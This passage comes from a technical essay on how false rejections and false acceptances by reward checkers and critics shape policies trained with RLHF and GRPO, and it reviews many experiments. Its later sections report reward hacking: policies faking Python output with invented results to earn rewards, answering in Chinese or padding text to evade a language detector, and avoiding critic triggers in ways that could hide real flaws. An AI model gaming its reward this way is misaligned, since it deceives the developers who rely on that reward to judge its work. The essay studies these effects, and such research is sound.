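where π_ref is the policy before this training. The odds of one output against another therefore change by a factor of exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1, the factor for the slice is exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.2. If the starting policy used a negative slice in half of its functions, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:5 and the share falls to about 17%, provided that the reward model scores the functions alike in every other respect.

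| KL penalty β | Share of functions with the slice (50% before training) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 4% |

At β = 1, the policy uses the slice exactly as often as the slice wins comparisons. Any smaller β weakens the penalty and exaggerates the raters' preference. A β of 0.1 is not extreme, and *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a method related to DPO.

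False alarms do the most damage when little else separates the outputs. If raters would prefer the one-line function 60% of the time without false alarms, it still wins 55% of the time with them. Training then raises its share of the policy's outputs from 50% to 89%, compared with 98% without false alarms. False alarms that make an output lose 8% of the comparisons it would otherwise win can reverse a preference only if fewer than about 54% of raters held it. Raters probably have only weak preferences about many of the choices that make code or prose clearer, since a rater in a hurry barely notices them.

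Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, offers evidence for this mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same chain, in which biased raters create a reward gap and the gap changes the policy. The paper also finds that training changes a behaviour's frequency less when the starting policy shows it almost always or almost never. With the numbers above, a slice that appears in 99% of functions before training would still appear in 95% afterwards.

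To test whether real reward models have such gaps, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the picked response agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest.

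Best-of-N sampling can suppress a pattern more strongly than training with a KL penalty, because the size of the reward gap hardly matters when candidates otherwise score the same. If half of all functions contain the slice and the reward model scores them slightly lower, the best of four contains it only when all four do, about 6% of the time. Other differences between real candidates weaken this effect.

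### Training on errors that depend on features

The formula describes an ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) follows the whole process from wrong labels to trained policy, though with simulated robots instead of language models. Gupta and Joshi cite it as a sign that the structure of errors matters for preference learning as well as for automatic checkers.

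A program took the rater's place. It compared pairs of movement clips by their true scores, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of its verdicts. They chose these verdicts either at random or according to some property of the pair, such as how alike the two clips were, how much the forces at the robots' joints differed, or how close together the reward model scored them. A reward model learned from the verdicts, and a policy learned from the reward model. The training method, RIME, also tried to detect and correct wrong labels along the way. These are some of the average final scores over five runs (higher is better):

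| Robot and type of error | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, pairs with close reward scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, pairs with different joint forces | 905 | 723 | 625 | 271 |

With 10% of labels wrong, feature-dependent errors did more damage than random ones in 83% of cases across three robots. On HalfCheetah, errors on close pairs eventually stopped the policy from learning anything. But on Walker, errors tied to joint forces did less damage than random ones, possibly because RIME, which filters labels, could detect a pattern in them. Scores varied widely between runs, so single cells in the table don't mean much. At least one method that didn't filter labels beat RIME in 56% to 94% of cases, depending on the robot.

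Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model to make the comparisons on a pole-balancing task. Its labels were wrong 46% of the time, yet the policy trained on them scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. The model mostly confused images that looked nearly identical, and mislabeling two almost equal clips does little harm. A nitpick that decides between two nearly identical answers may also do little harm, as long as nitpicks don't always favor the same kind of answer.

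When a feature triggers false alarms, the errors consistently count against answers that have it. Li and colleagues instead assumed that the chance of an error depends on the pair of clips and not on which clip comes first, so their errors are concentrated in certain comparisons but don't consistently count against one feature. Their results show that the location of errors matters, but they don't measure the effect of a one-sided penalty like the one false alarms create.

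### Reward models that read or write critiques

Giving the reward model the critique as well as the answer lets it attribute a loss to the critique, but this barely changes the result in the earlier worked example. There, the critic flagged 20% of correct outputs and raters accepted 40% of those flags, which gave the 8% figure. If the same rates apply to functions with the slice, a reward model that is given critiques learns no penalty for the 80% that the critic leaves alone. The flagged functions lose 40% of their comparisons outright and split the rest evenly, so they win 30%, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.85. If the critic keeps flagging 20% of such functions while the policy trains, the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.85 ≈ 0.17, about the same as before. With β = 0.1, the slice ends up in about 16% of functions instead of 17%.

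Giving the reward model critiques to read helps only if it can learn which ones to ignore. Raters reject some false flags, and if those flags have something in common, the reward model can learn to discount them. But it will learn to mark answers down for the false flags that most raters accept. Developers could instead score every output as if the critic had reported nothing, but they would lose much of what the critic got right.

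*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that reward models for simulated robots gained little from extra comparisons, which mostly reinforced their reliance on irrelevant features. A reward model that also received an accurate written reason for each preference kept improving. The reason identified the feature to credit, and a false critique would lead the model to credit the wrong one.

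Some developers skip the rater and let a critic change the label directly. In Yao and colleagues' system, three model judges score each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a critic then deducts up to 0.15 points from every score for the flaws it reports. An answer becomes a good example only if all three scores are at least 7, and a bad example only if none is above 4. In both cases the judges must also roughly agree, and the system discards everything else. The deduction is too small for a false alarm to turn a good example into a bad one; at most, it removes an answer that barely qualified. But a critic that repeatedly flags a harmless feature could still remove some of the good examples that contain it, and the feature would then be less common in the answers the policy learns to imitate.

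A reward model can also write a critique before giving a score. This may let it check an answer more carefully, but it can add new false flags. GPT-4o rejected many more correct functions when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its verdict and supply a fix. In the worked example, raters dismissed 60% of the false flags before they could affect a label. When a reward model writes critiques during the policy's training, no rater reads them, so any false flag the model doesn't discount lowers the reward.

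## Do false rejections only slow training, or change where it ends?

How much harm a false rejection does depends on what the training algorithm compares the reward with. In most of the research, the algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each answer with its group:

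advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and six are correct. With an accurate checker, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If the checker rejects one of the correct answers, that answer gets −1.29, the same as the two wrong ones, and the other five correct answers get +0.77. Now suppose all eight are correct. An accurate checker rewards them equally, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. A single false rejection gives the rejected answer −2.65 and the other seven +0.38. Groups like this become more common as the policy improves, so a growing share of its training signal comes from the checker's mistakes. If the mistakes are random, they affect every kind of correct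 answer equally often, and their effects roughly cancel over many groups.

### The sign of J decides the direction

On average, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and a flawed answer earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference between them is Youden's J:

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate.

GRPO subtracts the same group mean from the rewards of correct and flawed answers, which doesn't change the difference between them, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. A correct answer's advantage therefore exceeds a flawed one's by J/σ on average.

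Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to derive how the share of bad answers to a prompt, p, changes during training. In the simplest case,

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. When J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks toward zero. When J is zero, it drifts in no particular direction, and when J is negative, it grows until bad answers take over. Errors that leave J positive only slow things down. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to get to the same place, which is why Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate". (If the policy never produces a correct answer, p stays at 1 whatever the checker does, because training has nothing to reinforce.)

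To test the prediction, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked eight answers per problem, and a program then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The researchers left out the KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved |
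|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The model still learned something when the checker rejected 70% of correct answers, but it lost nearly all its ability when the checker was only slightly worse than chance. Answer length may have contributed to that collapse. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically got zero reward. This would have lowered J further.

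We can't tell from the table where training would end up, because accuracy was still rising in the runs with positive J when they stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

At J = 0.3, the runs with only false rejections did better than those with only false acceptances, and the formula may explain why. The model began with mostly wrong answers. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives out many rewards, so σ is large (about 0.44 at 12.8% accuracy). A checker that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 70% of correct ones gives out few, so σ is about 0.19. The same J therefore produces a push more than twice as strong with false rejections only. But for a policy that is right 90% of the time, the same formula implies that false rejections slow learning more.

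The formula doesn't explain every result, though. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports similar runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean training. At about 50% accuracy, the formula predicts that both kinds of error are equally harmful, but 10% false rejections lowered the average to 47.8% and 10% false acceptances lowered it to 46.8%.

### What the invented critic does to J

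In the earlier worked example, raters with a critic marked down 8% of correct outputs and let 37% of flawed ones through, so J was 0.55. Suppose the same raters working alone mark down 3% of correct outputs and let 60% of flawed ones through. Then J is 1 − 0.03 − 0.60 = 0.37. The critic improves the average signal but nearly triples the rate of false rejections.

If GRPO trained a policy directly on these verdicts and the errors were random, the policy would improve with or without the critic. The critic's advantage shrinks as the policy gets better. It raises J/σ by 28% when half of the policy's answers are correct, by 16% when 80% are, and by 3% when 95% are. Above about 97%, learning is faster with the rater alone, because nearly all the variation in the rewards then comes from false rejections. This reversal depends on dividing by σ. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips that step, learns about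 1.5 times as fast with the critic as without it at every stage.

So a developer can't judge a critic by its false alarms alone, since a critic that adds false rejections may still help training. But a critic that clearly helps a mediocre policy may do little for an excellent one, even with the same raters.

### How much random error can training absorb?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report the most striking tolerance of wrong rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward for a randomly chosen share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of problems reversed, J is 0.2, yet the model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

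A second experiment in the same paper makes this result less reassuring. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned most of the mathematics before this training, and that the rewards mainly brought out useful habits of reasoning. That seems right to me as an explanation of the scores, but it also makes the test a poor way to measure the harm from wrong rewards, because mislabelling correctness can't lower the score much if a reward that ignores correctness gets within six points of a perfect one.

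*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 models did not carry over to two other model families, Llama and OLMo. Memorised test problems may be part of the reason. Gupta and Joshi cite a check in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correctly reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

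Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others, mostly by the share of unit tests its programs passed. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for all 16 answers to a prompt at once. Reversing 20% of these groups lowered the score by less than 1 point compared with clean training, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. At 40%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.817. The uncertainty ranges allow for larger losses (up to 2.9 points at 20%), so the study doesn't establish a safe level of error.

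Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% outweigh them, and the average update still points in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. A rater who believes a false alarm instead marks down one answer and leaves the others alone, which changes the ranking within the group.

Plesner and colleagues found that errors in single answers lowered a model's best score more than errors in whole groups did. When they reversed the results of 10% of individual answers, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups. For GLM4 9B, the scores were 0.866 and 0.900. Lv and colleagues expected single-answer errors to matter little, and to slow training at most. The single-answer scores come from only one or two runs, but the comparisons suggest that the whole-group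 results make training look more tolerant of rater mistakes than it is.

### A grid of error rates

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The table shows the best score in each run, with false-rejection rates down the side and false-acceptance rates across the top:

| | 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
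| **15%** | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| **30%** | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| **40%** | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| **50%** | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The score in the bottom-left corner of the grid (0.896, with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances) is almost the same as the clean score, but Plesner and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that false rejections are harmless. Every setting used the same single random seed, so the grid doesn't show how much the scores vary by chance.

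The design also can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error. For each group, a program randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a fail and, separately, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If it did only one, all 16 answers ended up with the same result, and GRPO had nothing to compare. If it did both, the results were reversed. With rates of 50% and 5%, in either order, 47.5% of groups stay intact, 2.5% are reversed and 50% give the model no information about correctness. Because swapping the rates doesn't change these percentages, the gap between 0.896 and 0.878 in opposite corners isn't evidence of which error is worse.

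Even the value in the bottom-right corner, where J is zero, is far above the untrained model's 0.487. The researchers did not corrupt the small penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn to finish its answers in the right format.

### When training ends lower

Other experiments found much larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of problems, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to weaker reasoning skills. Gupta and Joshi also note that in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, an OLMo model ended lower when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

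El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, trained small models with Dr. GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and flipped the rewards of individual answers at random. These are some of the final accuracies:

| Model and problems | Clean reward | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
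| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

False rejections were 10 points more common than false acceptances in all of these runs. At J = 0.3, the larger Llama lost almost no accuracy, while Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size, lost more than half of its accuracy, so J alone isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

El Mansouri and colleagues also proved that random errors can lower the accuracy at which training ends. Their proof assumes a KL penalty of fixed strength β, which Rad and colleagues left out of their experiments. Training settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. Errors weaken that push, so training settles at a lower accuracy, and further training doesn't help. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result once they add the penalty. The policy still ends up better than it started as long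 as J is positive.

The proof allows the loss to be small. For a prompt that the starting policy answers correctly half the time, we can apply El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for standard GRPO to the invented rater. With β = 1, accuracy settles at about 80% with the critic and 76% without, compared with almost 100% for a perfect reward. With β = 0.1, all three end up near 100%. The penalty greatly reduces final accuracy only when it is strong or J is close to zero.

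Gupta and Joshi point to other differences that may explain the large losses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so training could end before a slower run caught up. They also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test with clipping restored, accuracy under noisy rewards rose by about 6 points. The distinction between slower training and a lower endpoint may not matter much to a developer with a fixed budget, who has to ship whatever model exists when the budget is spent.

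J also ranked two real reward models in the wrong order. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated that AceMath-7B-RM accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. They estimated that a second reward model, based on Llama 3.1, accepts 21.6% of wrong answers and rejects 32.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.46. Training with AceMath should therefore have worked better, but Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath and 64.0% with the other model. Qwen3-0.6B also did worse with AceMath.

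One possible explanation is that the estimates of J are inaccurate. The researchers made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a policy's own. The other possible explanation is that real false rejections aren't random. If AceMath consistently rejects certain kinds of correct answer, its overall J doesn't measure all of the damage.

### Structure matters more than rate

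The second explanation fits the main finding of Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their frequency. In their account, random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower final performance under a KL penalty or a fixed budget. Systematic errors that the policy can't turn into reward either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. False acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger are the most dangerous, and can stall or destroy training even when they are rare at first.

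This explains why some results seem to contradict each other. The claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough rests on random flips, while a study that called noisy data destructive used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Those errors don't cancel out because they all favour answers the model already tends to give.

In the synthesis, false rejections are the milder error because they withhold reward from good behaviour instead of giving it to bad behaviour. But they can still lower the final score. In one study, a rule-based checker rejected correct mathematics answers written in unexpected forms. The policy learned more slowly at first and ended at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a small model rechecked the rejected answers.

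False rejections can also be concentrated on hard problems, where the policy has most to learn. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. On the hardest quarter, its J is positive only if it accepts fewer than 51% of wrong answers. A checker could therefore have a clearly positive J overall and still give the policy no useful training signal, or a misleading one, on hard problems.

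### What doesn't carry over to human labels

Gupta and Joshi mostly left out reward models trained on human preferences. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematics. Math answers are right or wrong, so researchers can calculate J. For a summary or a piece of advice, raters may disagree about whether a flaw exists, and then neither error rate has a clear value.

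The closest evidence on preference labels comes from Lv and colleagues. They trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of answers to open-ended questions. They then trained policies with reward models that agreed with the annotators 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. The first two policies were about equally good, with a net difference of only 4% in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The third was clearly worse, 25% behind the best. Human judges broadly agreed with GPT-4o.

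This suggests that preference training also tolerates some error, but less than the mathematics results imply. The result doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the weakest reward model also gave most answers similar scores, which weakens the training signal even where the ranking is right. And because Lv and colleagues measured accuracy against the annotators' own choices, a false alarm that the annotators had believed would have counted as correct.

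The timing of the errors also differs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a program drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so an answer that lost its reward once could earn it the next time. More training steps can average out random errors of this kind. A rater's mistake stays in the dataset. The reward model learns from it once and then, unless developers retrain it, gives the same answer the same score throughout the policy's training, so more steps repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

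Most importantly, a critic's false alarms probably depend on what an answer looks like. If the invented rater's errors are as concentrated as in the earlier example, correct outputs with the trigger earn a reward only 20% of the time, while flawed outputs still earn one 37% of the time. J is still 0.55 across all outputs, but it is −0.17 between the correct outputs with the trigger and the flawed ones, so training pushes the policy away from those correct outputs harder than from the flawed ones.

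## Does the policy learn to avoid whatever sets off the critic?

The policy learns to avoid whatever sets off the critic when avoidance is easy. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers built an error into an otherwise accurate checker and watched the policy adapt. A program does the judging in these experiments, so they cover only the last step, from wrong rewards to the trained policy.

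Kazuki Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, in the main experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The models learned to solve sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer, so the researchers could track the policy's true accuracy alongside its reward. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Both models improved from roughly 20% correct to about 90% with an accurate checker.

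### Correct answers with the wrong brackets

In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer that contained `\[`, the code that opens a displayed equation in LaTeX. Models trained with an accurate checker used this piece of formatting more than any other, so the faulty checker was rejecting answers written in their usual style.

The policy wrote four answers to each problem. Suppose all four are correct and two contain the mark. The marked answers get a reward of 0 and the others get 1, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. Over many problems, the mark is the only consistent difference between low-reward and high-reward answers, so training makes it rarer, even if the policy is never told what the checker penalizes. Once the mark is gone, the checker is accurate again, and the policy can learn arithmetic from its rewards.

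These are the final scores on 500 new problems:

| The checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |

OLMo ended 13 points higher when the checker always rejected answers with the mark, which OLMo could avoid, than when the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random. Systematic false rejections can therefore do less harm than random ones.

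The third row fits this account less well. There the policy had to use the mark to earn a reward. That should be just as easy, and it was for Qwen, but OLMo ended almost 9 points below its clean score. It might have caught up with more than 500 steps. Egashira and colleagues describe systematic false rejections as causing delay, but this run is an exception in their own results.

### Answering in Chinese

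A harsher checker rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The problems were in English, so at first nearly every correct answer lost its reward. The few correct answers that weren't classified as English kept theirs, which was enough for the models to start learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words until the program no longer classified them as English. Both models then learned to add, but later than they otherwise would have.

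The study measures whether the final number is right, and by that measure the only harm these escapes do is lost time. Someone who asks a question in English and gets a reply in Chinese may consider that a harm too. The reward didn't account for the language or readability of the answers, so training gave the policy no incentive to preserve either.

OLMo's trick is the more worrying of the two. It kept using English and changed only whether the English was detected. A policy that loses reward for using negative slices could similarly write `start = -n` on one line and `items[start:]` on the next. If the critic flags only the compact form, this removes the false alarm but adds a pointless line to the code. The same trick could hide a construct that the critic was right to flag.

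### Why false acceptances do more damage

In all of those runs, the policy still had to get the sum right to earn the reward. A false rejection removes some ways of earning it, but the remaining ways still require a correct answer, whereas a false acceptance lets the policy earn the reward without one.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by making the checker reward some wrong answers as well as all the correct ones:

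| Wrong answers that also earned a reward | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Those less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, which left the algorithm with nothing to compare, so the policy stopped improving. When the checker accepted answers containing "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with that word and otherwise did mostly sound arithmetic, but right and wrong answers soon earned the same reward. When the checker accepted answers containing "python", the policy wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output. In one sample, the invented result was −33.054, and the correct answer was 79.637.

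To explain why one word stalled training and another wrecked it, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t,

where A*(y) is the advantage that y would have under an accurate checker. Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones, with true advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1. The number tells you whether the behaviour that comes with a trigger tends to go with right answers or wrong ones.

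The researchers then trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger for a false reward. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers before training.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Answers with it at the start | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
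| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in correct working, so rewarding them produced a plateau. The last is part of the instructions, and the model began repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was half as common at the start, and it faded before doing any harm. A policy also can't exploit a trigger it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve looked much like the clean one.

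The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced strictly fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the rewards consistently pushed its answers too high or too low. The outcome also depended on how often a trigger received a false reward. When "python" received one only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely.

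Critics wrongly reject some answers and wrongly reward others, and how a policy avoids one error can affect its exposure to the other. In another run, the checker rejected all English answers and falsely rewarded non-English ones that contained "Certainly". Qwen was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese and had no reason to use the word. OLMo, which was still writing something close to English, collapsed.

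### Checkers that nobody sabotaged

Policies sometimes learn to avoid setting off real checkers too. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with Math-Verify, a rule-based program that extracts a final answer and compares it with a reference. The models learned to append `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that frames the final answer and makes it easy for the program to find.

This habit is harmless, and it may explain why a much more accurate checker barely improved training. Chen and colleagues' checker judged about 97% of a varied set of test answers correctly, compared with 66% for Math-Verify. But according to Gupta and Joshi, replacing Math-Verify with it during training improved the policy by only 0.8 points. If the policy puts every answer in a box, Math-Verify's trouble with finding answers hardly matters any more, so a better checker adds little.

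A policy can avoid false rejections by sticking to one format if that format is always safe, which isn't true of every checker. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a popular rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation between the answer and the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers on average, mostly those written in unusual forms.

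When Xu and colleagues trained policies with the checker, false rejections still affected about 20% of answers on average, even though these triggers seem as easy to drop as `\[`. This is probably because the policy can't see the reference answer. If one answer key has x > 2 and the next has (3, ∞), a policy that always uses the same notation will lose one of the two rewards.

The policy can also fail to learn avoidance when format is what sets off the critic. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which false rejections depended on format. The policy scored 20.4, compared with 31.2 when the training algorithm compensated for the errors. If the policy could easily have switched to a safe format, compensation shouldn't have helped that much.

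### When the alternative is worse

Dropping `\[` did no harm because a sum has the same answer without it. Replacing a negative slice with a loop does almost no harm either. Other triggers are part of the best way to do the task, so avoiding them makes the work worse.

Suppose a coding task has two kinds of solution. Approach A calls a well-tested external program, and approach B rewrites that program from scratch. The policy gets A right 90% of the time and B right 75% of the time. The critic often reports a security hole in the external call where there is none, so 30% of correct A outputs lose their reward, compared with 5% of correct B outputs. If flawed outputs never earn anything, the average rewards are

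A: 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63

B: 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71.

All of the rates are invented. B earns more reward, so training moves the policy toward B. If the policy started with an even mix of the two, its reward rises from 0.67 to 0.71 while its true accuracy falls from 82.5% to 75%. A developer who watches only the reward sees an improvement. Checking Youden's J wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is 0.81 for the even mix and positive for each approach alone.

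Within each approach, training still favours correct outputs over flawed ones. The damage comes from the choice between approaches. In general, A keeps its lead only if

q_A · (1 − f_A) > q_B · (1 − f_B),

where q is the share of an approach's outputs that are correct and f is the share of those that lose their reward. With the numbers above, A stays ahead as long as the critic costs it fewer than about 21% of its correct outputs. A critic with a false-alarm rate below that does no lasting harm here, and one slightly above it can change which approach the policy ends up using.

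Missed flaws widen B's lead over A. If 37% of flawed outputs are also rewarded, as with the invented raters from earlier, A averages 0.667 and B averages 0.805. B gains more because it produces more flawed outputs.

The drop in accuracy can be temporary. The policy may get better at B with practice, and if it eventually gets B right 90% of the time, the false alarms have only delayed it. But if B is harder to get right, accuracy stays lower however long training lasts. After enough training, the policy rarely writes an A solution, so even a corrected critic would have few to reward.

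"Delay only" is therefore a fair description of most of the arithmetic results with false rejections, but it depends on the policy being able to drop the trigger and still be right. None of those experiments gave the policy a choice between a good approach that drew false rejections and a worse one that didn't.

A writer can face the same choice, though this is an analogy and not evidence about models. Suppose an AI-text detector wrongly flags a student's own essay as machine-written. The student can rewrite it in a different style until the detector passes it. If the original style was just a habit, the essay loses little, but if the student needed long sentences to make a careful argument, the rewrite may lose that argument.

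### Code and static analysers

Some developers now use static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it, in training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious findings from Bandit, an analyser for Python. Bandit flags constructs such as `eval`, which runs text as code, and unsafe ways of starting other programs. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that another analyser, CodeQL, can raise false alarms when it treats too broad a pattern as risky. Training with such analysers could produce the example above, because a reward that penalises a pattern also penalises its safe uses. Neither paper tests whether a policy gives up safe and useful constructs as a result.

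*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) offers evidence that methods for making code look safe to a scanner can ruin it. The study tested four such methods and checked the same code for both security and function. The methods often removed the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, a model had written a working function that created a set of files but had a real security flaw. With one of the methods applied, the model wrote only the imports and the function's first line, in which a scanner would find nothing wrong.

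This is only indirect evidence about false alarms. None of the four methods used reinforcement learning, and the flaw in that example was real. But the scanner doesn't check whether the code works, so deleting code can remove a warning whether or not the warning was correct. A reward that also includes tests, like the one in *SecureCodeRL*, discourages deletion, but it doesn't discourage switching to a clumsier solution that passes the same tests.

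Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Beyond Execution*. They trained code models using the score from Pylint, an analyser that reports errors such as undefined names but also flags style problems. One model, DiffuCoder, became better at writing working code even though it wasn't rewarded for code that worked. It solved 67.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, compared with 53.9% when unit tests supplied the reward.

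Most of that gain may have little to do with the issues Pylint flags. Training with a reward that checked only whether the output contained code in the right format reached 65.2%. The unit tests were a weak baseline because the model failed nearly all of them early on, which left it little to learn from. On two other benchmarks, Pylint's advantage over tests was less than one point, and a second model benefited less consistently. The study still shows that a reward can include nitpicks and remain useful, as long as satisfying them doesn't interfere with correctness.

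### A subject the policy can't leave

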